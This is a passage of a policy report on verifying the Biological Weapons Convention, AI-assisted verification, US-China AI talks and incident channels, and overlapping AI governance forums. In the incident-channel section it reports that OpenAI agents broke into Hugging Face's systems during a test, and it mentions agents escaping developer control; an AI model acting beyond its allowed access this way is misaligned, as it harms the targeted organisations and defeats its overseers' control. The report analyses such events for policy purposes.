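In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol and said redrafting could not fix it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, because a weapons programme could hide in an undeclared building or pass for legitimate work in a declared one. They also thought visits would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories, and that the protocol could weaken export controls. The talks collapsed, although the Ad Hoc Group's mandate has never formally ended.

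Critics replied that nobody had promised certainty, and that declarations and visits would have made cheating harder because a state would have had to keep a false story consistent across documents, buildings and staff. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty already protected trade secrets by letting companies cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms. Critics also pointed out that American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits, so it was odd for the United States to reject the result as too weak.

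The American objections were compatible, since a visit can expose a company's secrets and still miss a weapon. Washington was probably right that the protocol could not have reliably found a secret weapons program like Biopreparat. Its case for having no protocol at all was weaker, because no proposal since then has come close to putting inspectors into biological facilities. Guthrie observes that nobody has thoroughly re-examined the technical side of verification since the experts reported in 1993, before anyone had sequenced the genome of a free-living organism.

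### What chemical inspectors can do

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines what it bans by purpose, but it has a full inspectorate at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which employs about 500 people. The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, and a factory that makes or uses more than a set amount of them must declare this and accept inspections. By 2023 the organisation's inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes.

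Much of this work is accounting. Inspectors compare the quantities entering a plant with those leaving and ask about any shortfall. Guthrie points out that this method works poorly for biology because living things reproduce and die. A bacterium that divides every half-hour can have a billion descendants after 15 hours, so even an accurate count of a laboratory's vials on Monday is little help in estimating what it could have by Wednesday.

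Chemical weapons inspections have limits too. In 2017 inspectors certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks. The next year a former Russian spy was poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no member did so in its first quarter-century. Even so, the inspectorate has given governments trained staff, laboratories and routine contact with industry that the BWC does not provide, so they do not have to improvise after every accusation about chemical weapons.

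### Four years of talks

In 2022 the parties broke a 21-year deadlock by setting up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group has seven topics: peaceful cooperation, advances in science, voluntary reporting, compliance and verification, national laws, help for countries under attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. It had 60 days of meetings over four years to cover them.

The chairman of the BWC Working Group, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has worked through a draft report paragraph by paragraph, and delegations had agreed on about half of the text by December 2025. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Meyer opened the second-to-last session in August 2026 by citing reports that AI had designed viruses not seen before in nature. When several delegations then refused to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted in private,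 he suggested that everybody go home and "think about if they want to be serious", and ended the first day early.

By the Friday, the parties had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. They are further apart than that figure suggests, because the remaining text includes the hardest questions and every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails.

The last session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on the 11th. If it produces a report, the Tenth Review Conference can act on it in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to a United Nations transcript. Some delegates have privately begun to discuss working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead, which bans the use of biological weapons and contains no promises about sharing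 technology.

Even success in December would not create inspections. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes another working group, which would develop "concrete compliance and verification measures" and could consider on-site checks, compulsory declarations and a permanent organisation. The new group would decide by consensus and report to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032. The draft would also raise the support unit's staff from four to seven.

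### Who may refuse to sell what

The hardest dispute in August was about trade. Article X requires the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology, but Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. A fermenter used to make vaccines can also be used to make weapons, so an exporting government may think Article III requires it to refuse a sale, while the buyer thinks Article X entitles it to buy the fermenter.

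Exporting countries want to keep the right to decide which transfers to allow, and importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. The Indian delegate leading the private talks in August named the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. The two sides agreed on one paragraph about limits to transfers, after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had said. But those conferences had told states both not to restrict peaceful trade and to maintain effective export controls, so each side can quote the part that supports its position. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that the treaty sets no standard for complying with the article, which leaves each state to interpret it.

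The disagreement then shifted to wording. The United States wanted the text to say that a new cooperation body "may" report on its work, while Iran insisted on "will".

AI could make this dispute worse. Anthropic already limits its least restricted biology model to approved organisations, and the United States restricts the chips that such models run on. A country shut out of both could argue that it is missing "scientific and technological information" that Article X entitles it to.

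### Independent advice on science

The most useful measure the parties could adopt soon is a permanent system for scientific advice. In the current design, a Review Group open to all parties would discuss new developments, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would report on them. Temporary groups could study particular subjects, normally at 60 days' notice. The parties would receive a report every year, and each review conference would receive a five-year compilation. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the reporting schedule as one of the clearest gains of the August session.

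Delegates have long agreed that the experts should serve as individuals and not speak for their governments. They have found it harder to settle what happens if an expert hides a conflict of interest, how to replace an expert who leaves, and whether the reports need consensus. Many would accept a report that sets out conflicting expert views. That matters for AI because a committee that had to agree on every sentence could easily fail to report anything about how much a model helps a novice.

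The UN scientific panel covers AI in general, whereas these experts would advise the governments responsible for controlling biological weapons, in the forum where those governments meet. They could give Washington and Beijing a common interpretation of results such as those of the Active Site trial.

Creating the scientific body also depends on the trade dispute. Developing countries want a cooperation mechanism at least as much as richer ones want scientific advice, and Guthrie judges that the parties are unlikely to adopt either without the other. The parties have not agreed on how to pay for cooperation. The Netherlands wants the European Union, which is not a party, to be able to contribute, but in August the United States objected to taking money from outside the membership without making clear why.

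### Where governments stand

On verification, the main positions are these:

- **The United States** wants any discussion of verification to concentrate on Articles I and II, which cover banned weapons and their destruction. In August it again raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding".
- **Russia** has long called for a binding protocol but guards its power to block. It wants consensus written into the new bodies' rules, and wants states to report on military laboratories they run abroad, a demand aimed mainly at Washington.
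- **China** also favours a binding protocol. It sides with importing countries on trade and wants recognition for the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that Chinese researchers helped to write. The United States proposed deleting the reference to them.
- **The European Union** supports verification and is willing to use voluntary measures, such as visits between friendly laboratories, while binding ones are out of reach.
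- **The non-aligned states**, a large group of mostly developing countries, want binding rules that cover the whole treaty, including the promise of cooperation. India has asked that any verification apply equally to all.

A government risks little by supporting a binding protocol if it expects Washington to refuse one. CBW Events reported in August that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft and that two, Iran and Russia, had raised objections in recent sessions. Their ministers had met the week before and agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums, including this one.

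### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged diplomats to treat the proposal as a political opening and not get stuck on the technical details.

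Very little followed Trump's speech. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical post on the disarmament blog The Trench, notes that he spent less than two of its 58 minutes on the subject and that the White House published no plan. On 15 December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, presented the initiative in Geneva at a lunchtime event alongside the annual meeting of the parties. He suggested that AI could help countries fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, spot outbreaks early and improve the screening of DNA orders. He said it might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not explain how. The annual meeting lasted only that day because Russia had blocked its agenda.

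The United States submitted no working paper on the system to the December 2025 session. CBW Events' reports on the next two sessions, in February and August 2026, do not mention it either.

Several of DiNanno's suggestions are sensible. AI could translate and compare thousands of pages of national reports, which four staff cannot do, making it easier to notice when a country's report contradicts its scientific publications. But a system that looked for secret weapons programmes would also need records of who bought equipment and nutrients for growing microbes, orders for synthetic DNA, satellite images, data on outbreaks, and samples and logbooks from inside laboratories. Companies and governments hold most of this information, and a government with a secret programme would withhold or falsify its share.

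Trade records have helped expose a biological weapons program before. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons. AI might have found that discrepancy sooner. But the Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country, and the inspectors could demand an explanation and keep returning until they got one.

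Iraq's quantities exposed its weapons programme, but a cautious state could stay within the amounts that a vaccine factory needs. Fluegel explains that the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme. Defensive research makes this harder, because scientists may study how a pathogen spreads in order to protect people from it. The difference is what the people in charge plan to do, and the best evidence of that usually comes from internal documents or defectors such as Pasechnik.

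Even an accurate AI system would wrongly flag many laboratories, because weapons programmes are rare. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories and five of them work on weapons. A system that catches 90 per cent of those five and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest will flag about 104 laboratories, of which four or five work on weapons. Inspectors would then have to visit all of them, and the treaty has no inspectors. Developers would also struggle to measure the system's error rates, since there are only a few confirmed programmes to test it on.

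If an American company's model flagged a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would suspect the model, and Washington would react the same way to a Chinese model that flagged an American laboratory. Both would find it easier to accept an open-weight model that they could examine and run on the same evidence, although open weights would also make it easier for a violator to practise evading detection.

### Old obstacles and new ones

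Most of the obstacles to verification are older than the AI rivalry, and the BWC would still have no inspectors if Washington and Beijing settled all their differences over chips and models. Biology was already dual-use in 1972. Exporters and importers have been arguing for decades, and the United States rejected the protocol in 2001. The consensus rule gives any determined government a veto, with or without AI. The two governments objecting most in 2026, Russia and Iran, are not leaders in AI.

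The rivalry does add some difficulties. It gives each side a reason to distrust the other's verification software, and it adds chips and models to the goods that importing countries resent being refused. It probably also strengthens the old objection about trade secrets, because a laboratory that uses AI to design drugs may have valuable data and models to protect as well as its recipes. The United States voted against the UN's AI panel because it distrusts international bodies that assess technology, and that distrust may also make it warier of a scientific committee in Geneva.

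AI has also brought the treaty some attention it would not otherwise have had. Trump raised verification only as a use for AI, and Fluegel suggests building on that by helping poorer countries use American AI tools for medicine and for their treaty reports. This could both advance the aims of Article X and help American exporters. China would presumably respond by offering its own tools, which might also benefit the recipient countries.

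The lack of inspectors matters most when states cheat. Article IV already requires governments to act against private individuals and groups, and they could do so without waiting for 2032.

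## What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a line for warning each other about dangerous AI models and to hold regular talks on AI. They do not need a new treaty to exchange these warnings. Their other agreements on AI since 2023 appear only in short statements and officials' accounts of meetings. None of the agreements limits what either country's companies may build.

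### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table". Each side published its own account, and they produced no joint statement, joint project or set of rules.

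In *Keeping the genie bottled*, the Chinese scholars Sun and Zhang (2024) called the Geneva meeting professional and constructive and urged both governments to hold such talks regularly. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the meeting stalled and want future delegations to pair senior officials with people who understand the technology.

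Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported, in almost the same words, that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

That promise covers only the final decision. A computer could still detect incoming missiles, choose targets and recommend a strike, and the person deciding might have only minutes to question the recommendation. Sun writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and that the two countries still have to identify red lines both could accept. The promise was also easy to make, since neither government was known to want a computer to launch its missiles.

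*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, called the results of the talks "modest". The two governments held no more official talks on AI risks until 2026.

### Three summits in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). They signed nothing on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that both spoke of "strategic stability", but Washington used the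 phrase to promote a set of deals while Beijing used it to promote a doctrine.

The dialogue began in New York in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held this first dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. Trade officials meet often, so the AI talks can use an existing working relationship, but the talks may stop if the trade truce collapses.

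Trump was saying something different in public. He had just told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that on 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Within hours Xi, standing beside him at the White House, said that AI must always stay under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that Xi was somewhat open to limits.

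The two governments published their results on 26 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which includes an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American text, which is nearly identical but uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

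On 10 November Bessent said of the next summit, in Shenzhen, that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Washington announced its new chip rule on 16 November, and the leaders met on 19 November.

Most public information about the AI discussions at Shenzhen comes from American television interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military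 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China's official account gives much less detail. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's proposal, does not record Trump's agreement, and does not mention guardrails or military AI.

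| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | On "super intelligence", next exchange by November | On AI, next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |
| Guardrails (November) | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | No mention |
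| Military AI (November) | Humans involved in major military actions | AI in general to remain under human control |
| Testing methods (November) | Bessent expected an exchange, before the summit | No mention |

### Super intelligence or artificial intelligence

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing kept using "AI" in its September list and again after Shenzhen. Either Xi did not agree to the new term, or he did and his government does not use it in public.

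The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But an ordinary chatbot that helped someone make a virus would not be a super intelligence in the usual sense of the term. An official could use this ambiguity as an excuse not to send an embarrassing warning. One sentence in each text could have removed the ambiguity.

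The governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Washington wants the talks to stay bilateral, while Beijing treats them as an addition to the UN's work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry spokesman replied that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

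### Did the November dialogue happen?

By early December, neither government had announced a separate November session of the dialogue. Officials may count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since the leaders discussed AI there and Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Officials may also have met privately. But there is no public sign that technical staff met, or that anyone exchanged the testing methods Bessent had mentioned.

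Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Officials have described a trade agenda for that meeting, covering cuts in import duties on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the tariff truce, which expires in January. Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two leaders could still announce an office to run the incident channel or a date for the next talks, since neither step requires the consent of other G20 members.

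### How an incident channel would work

The governments have published no design for the channel, so what follows is an outline of what any working version would need.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. If they had broken into Alibaba's instead, Chinese security staff would have seen a skilled attack coming from American computers, and Beijing might have suspected American intelligence. A quick warning that a test had gone wrong could have prevented retaliation.

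But an intelligence agency caught in the act would say the same thing, so an assurance alone would do little to convince China. The warning would have to include details that China could check, such as the internet addresses the agents had used, when they started, whether OpenAI had stopped them and how to block any that remained.

Someone would first have to decide that the event was serious enough to report. If the threshold is too low, the receiving office gets so many messages that it stops reading them carefully, and if it is too high, the sender can nearly always find a reason to keep quiet. It would help to agree in advance on a list of examples, which might include an AI agent outside its developer's control, the theft of a dangerous model, and an AI-run attack that another country could mistake for an act of war.

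Each government would also need an office that is staffed day and night, has technical experts on call and can send a first message without waiting for the president's approval. The message could briefly state what happened, which model was involved, whether the danger continues and what the other country can do to protect itself. It would not have to reveal model weights or training methods. The receiving office would confirm that it understood, ask questions and get updates at agreed intervals until both sides considered the incident closed.

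All of this, including a fast line to Beijing, depends on the US government learning of the incident quickly. The armed forces would tell a president about a missile accident, but news of an AI accident would come from a company, which no federal law requires to report it. California, though, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

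### The 1963 hotline

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The original hotline carried text and had no telephone. Washington and Moscow agreed to it in June 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate and think. Operators tested the link around the clock.

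The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders why, so that they would not think the United States was joining the war.

The 1963 agreement did not require either side to send messages. A 1971 agreement required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up permanently staffed centres to exchange routine notices, such as notices of missile tests. Staff who handle routine messages every week are more likely to handle an urgent one properly.

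The AI channel could follow the 1963 model, which leaves each message to a leader's judgement, or the 1971 model, which creates a duty to notify. The American proposal for a notification mechanism seems closer to the 1971 model, but the texts of September 2026 promise only a channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The centres of 1987 are a good precedent.

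### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and agreed on another between their defence ministries in 2008. Neither has been dependable. In April 2001, an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

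The equipment worked on these occasions. Chinese officials often need approval from their superiors before they can talk, and Beijing has also used silence to show displeasure. Some Chinese strategists argue that reliable crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

That last objection applies less to AI accidents, because Beijing has as much reason as Washington to want a warning about them. But Beijing could refuse to answer during a dispute over Taiwan, when an AI-run cyberattack would be easiest to mistake for the start of a war. Both sides could reduce this risk by sending written warnings to a technical office, which can act on them without appearing to make a political concession. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the September agreement's emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make the relationship more durable, according to ABC News'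 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### What the two governments have left open

- **What counts as an incident.** It is unclear whether an event must have caused harm, whether it must affect the other country, and whether today's models count as "super intelligence".
- **Who runs the channel.** Neither government has named an office. The Treasury negotiated it on the American side, but it does not test AI models.
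- **Whether warning is a duty.** The two governments have announced no deadline, no minimum content for a message and no consequence for staying silent.
- **What "minimum guardrails" are.** By Trump's own account, he and Xi did not discuss this.
- **What military AI may do.** In one interview Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions".
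- **How anyone would check.** Neither side has proposed a way to confirm that the other keeps humans involved.

Bessent's two versions of the military understanding would have very different effects. If humans must take part in every military decision, the rule would cover a drone choosing its target and a missile defence system that has seconds to react. A rule covering only the launch of major operations would ban almost nothing that armed forces now do. Someone who approves a hundred targets an hour without examining any could also count as "involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

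### Is biology on the agenda?

Neither government's public account of the 2026 talks mentions biological weapons in connection with AI. The dialogue covers "risks and benefits", so either side could raise the subject, and officials may have done so in private.

People outside government have been more explicit. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that countries should begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander include weapons-related misuse in their list of subjects for the official talks. According to an essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, American and Chinese experts already discuss AI and biology in unofficial meetings. Diplomats could draw on several years of preparation if they took the subject up.

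### A warning about a model already released

Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model, and a month later its testers remove the safeguards and find that the model gives serious help to a novice trying to make a dangerous virus.

The company has reasons to say nothing, because it could lose users and get into trouble with regulators. If it does tell the authorities, an official has to decide whether a discovery that has hurt nobody is an "incident". California's law would raise a similar difficulty for an American company, because it defines an incident mostly in terms of harm that has happened or a system that has evaded control.

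If Beijing sends a warning, it could name the model, describe in general terms the kind of help it gives, and explain how confident the testers are. It should leave out the model's answers, which might help an attacker. American scientists could then download the model and check the finding within days, without having to trust Beijing. Washington could ask American websites to stop distributing the model, tell sellers of synthetic DNA which orders to examine more closely, and have American developers look for the same weakness in their own models.

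Neither government could use the channel to retrieve copies of the model that people had already downloaded, or to find out who had them. The channel would not oblige Beijing to stop the company from distributing the model or releasing a better one. Other countries would be just as exposed but would not receive the warning unless one of the two governments passed it on.

If the model were American and available only as a service, the developer could block the dangerous requests itself, perhaps within hours. A warning would still help Beijing, because Chinese models might reach the same ability some months later. But Washington would reveal to a rival how capable American AI had become, and Chinese officials could not test the model. Some might see the warning as an attempt to discourage Chinese open releases.

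The channel would work best for open-weight models, though mainly by giving other defences, such as DNA screening, time to adjust. The two governments could make warnings about these models more likely by agreeing now that a discovery about a released model counts as an incident.

### Cooperation or cheap signals

On the hopeful view, these talks show that rivals can separate catastrophic risks from the rest of their competition. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that diplomacy on AI is essential because competition is intense. The hotline supports his argument, since Washington and Moscow set it up while building missiles aimed at each other. The Shenzhen meeting also went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip rules, and the following week Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium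 ban, although it could have retaliated. Trump moved from rejecting guardrails in September to favouring minimal ones in November.

Sceptics can reply that none of this required either leader to give anything up. A promise is informative only if a government that meant to break it would have been reluctant to make it. In the trust game described earlier, a government that planned to race would still gain if its rival held back, so it would make the same promises as a sincere one. Washington has acted on chips but only talked about safety. When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he also said that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

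Experts disagree about whether the chip controls and the safety talks can stay separate. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls from the talks so that a trade dispute cannot block an exchange about testing. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* cites Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, who thinks technical talks will become harder if a strategy publicly portrays Chinese AI progress as dependent on illicit copying and loopholes. It also cites the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who suggests that Washington consider loosening its controls in return for a safety pact.

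Mallaby's bargain would give Beijing a reason to accept real limits, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. But the bargain would also give up some of the American lead in exchange for promises nobody yet knows how to check. The separation MacCarthy and Schonander recommend seems wiser for an exchange of warnings, because a warning helps the receiver whatever happens to chip sales. A limit on training, however, would affect the competition directly, and Beijing would probably want something in return.

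The record so far supports the hopeful view about communication but not about restraint. The United States and China have kept talking through a serious dispute over chips, and each would benefit from hearing about the other's accidents, but neither has yet given up anything it wanted. A government would show stronger commitment if it used the channel to report a dangerous failure by one of its own leading companies, because it would lose some prestige and perhaps some sales by doing so.

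## How fragmented forums help and hinder agreement

The incident channel serves only the United States and China. Other governments discuss AI in a growing number of larger forums. Some include both countries and others only one, but none requires both to do anything about AI.

### The forums and who is missing

| Forum | Members | Legal force | Main subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
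| AI summits, 2023–26 | 28 countries at first, about 90 by 2026 | None | Safety, later investment and access | Signed all but Paris | Signed all but Seoul |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | None | AI in general | Working-level delegation | Takes part |
| Council of Europe convention | 20 countries and the EU have signed | Binding once in force | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Signed, not ratified | Absent |
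| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Voluntary | How developers manage risk | Member | Absent |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Voluntary | Methods for testing models | Member | Absent |
| WAICO | 38 countries | Treaty that sets up an organisation | Skills, technology, industry | Absent | Founder and host |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by June 2026 | None | Supply chains for chips and minerals | Leader | Absent |
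| Military AI summits, 2023–26 | 35 countries signed in 2026 | None | Use by armed forces | Did not sign in 2026 | Signed only in 2023 |

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that named biotechnology among the areas where frontier AI could be dangerous. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU were more specific. They said that models that could help private groups make biological weapons would pose a severe risk, and they promised to work on risk thresholds in time for the next summit. China attended but did not sign. France, the next host, turned the discussion towards investment and access, and no thresholds appeared. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration.

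Both leading countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, and found no concrete commitments in it. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The summits roughly tripled their signatories but dropped their most specific language on biology. They have no permanent secretariat, and each host can abandon what the last one started.

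The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members had a seat, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Governments exchange views there but cannot adopt rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth. It adds that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the UN's scientific panel has three years.

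The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is the only one of these instruments that would create legal duties about how people build and use AI. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and according to Eunews at least three must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are. Each party also chooses how to apply the convention to companies. The EU will use its AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

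In 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, wrote a voluntary code for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima process. The code covers biological risks, and companies can report publicly on how they follow it. At the June 2026 summit in Évian, the leaders had lunch with AI executives but did not mention the process in their final texts. In November 2024, governments launched a network of AI institutes, the public bodies that test models. Its members have run joint tests, but no Chinese institute belongs to it.

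Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing China's alternative, WAICO, in Shanghai in July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. China was the first to ratify the agreement, in November, when WAICO had 38 members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). A Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO's three priorities, which do not include testing dangerous models, are training and technology for developing countries, matching suppliers with buyers, and support for the UN.

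The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025, intended to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In November 2026 India, the United States and eight other countries signed a further declaration on protecting those supplies, as Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports. Some governments have joined groups on both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July, and Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention before joining WAICO. These countries evidently use membership more to keep their options open than to pick a side.

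The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of declarations on military AI. The United States and China both endorsed the first, at The Hague in 2023, but neither endorsed the one at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The UN's scientific panel can't fill this gap because its mandate excludes military AI.

### How a regime complex works

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a "regime complex". Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 for institutions that partly overlap on one subject, with none having authority over the others. Their example was the ownership of seeds and other plant material. A UN food agency had treated this material as the common heritage of mankind, a biodiversity treaty gave each country rights over its own plants, and trade rules required governments to protect the rights of plant breeders. A government that disliked the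 rules in one forum could seek different rules in another.

Being able to choose where a subject is negotiated mainly helps powerful states, because Washington and Beijing can create new forums while most governments can only choose among existing ones. In the 1980s the United States was dissatisfied with the UN agency for intellectual property, where developing countries had a majority. It took the subject into trade negotiations, where it could offer access to its market, and got a binding agreement in 1994. Something similar is happening with AI. Washington prefers to deal with Beijing directly, and Beijing describes the UN as the main channel while it builds WAICO. A government that opposes limits on open-weight models can bring the subject to WAICO, whose priorities include building open-source ecosystems.

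Forums differ in which AI risks they cover. The OECD distinguishes an AI "incident", in which harm has happened, from an AI "hazard", which could plausibly lead to harm. An open-weight model found to help novices make a virus is a hazard under the OECD's definition, but neither California's law nor the channel between Washington and Beijing clearly covers such a case. A company could therefore report the discovery to one body and lawfully withhold it from another.

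Definitions also affect which country a rule restricts more. James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, recalls that in talks on conventional weapons China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. Both countries could do the same in talks on AI. A cap on the largest training runs would restrict American companies first, because Chinese companies are short of chips, and a ban on releasing weights would mostly restrict Chinese companies.

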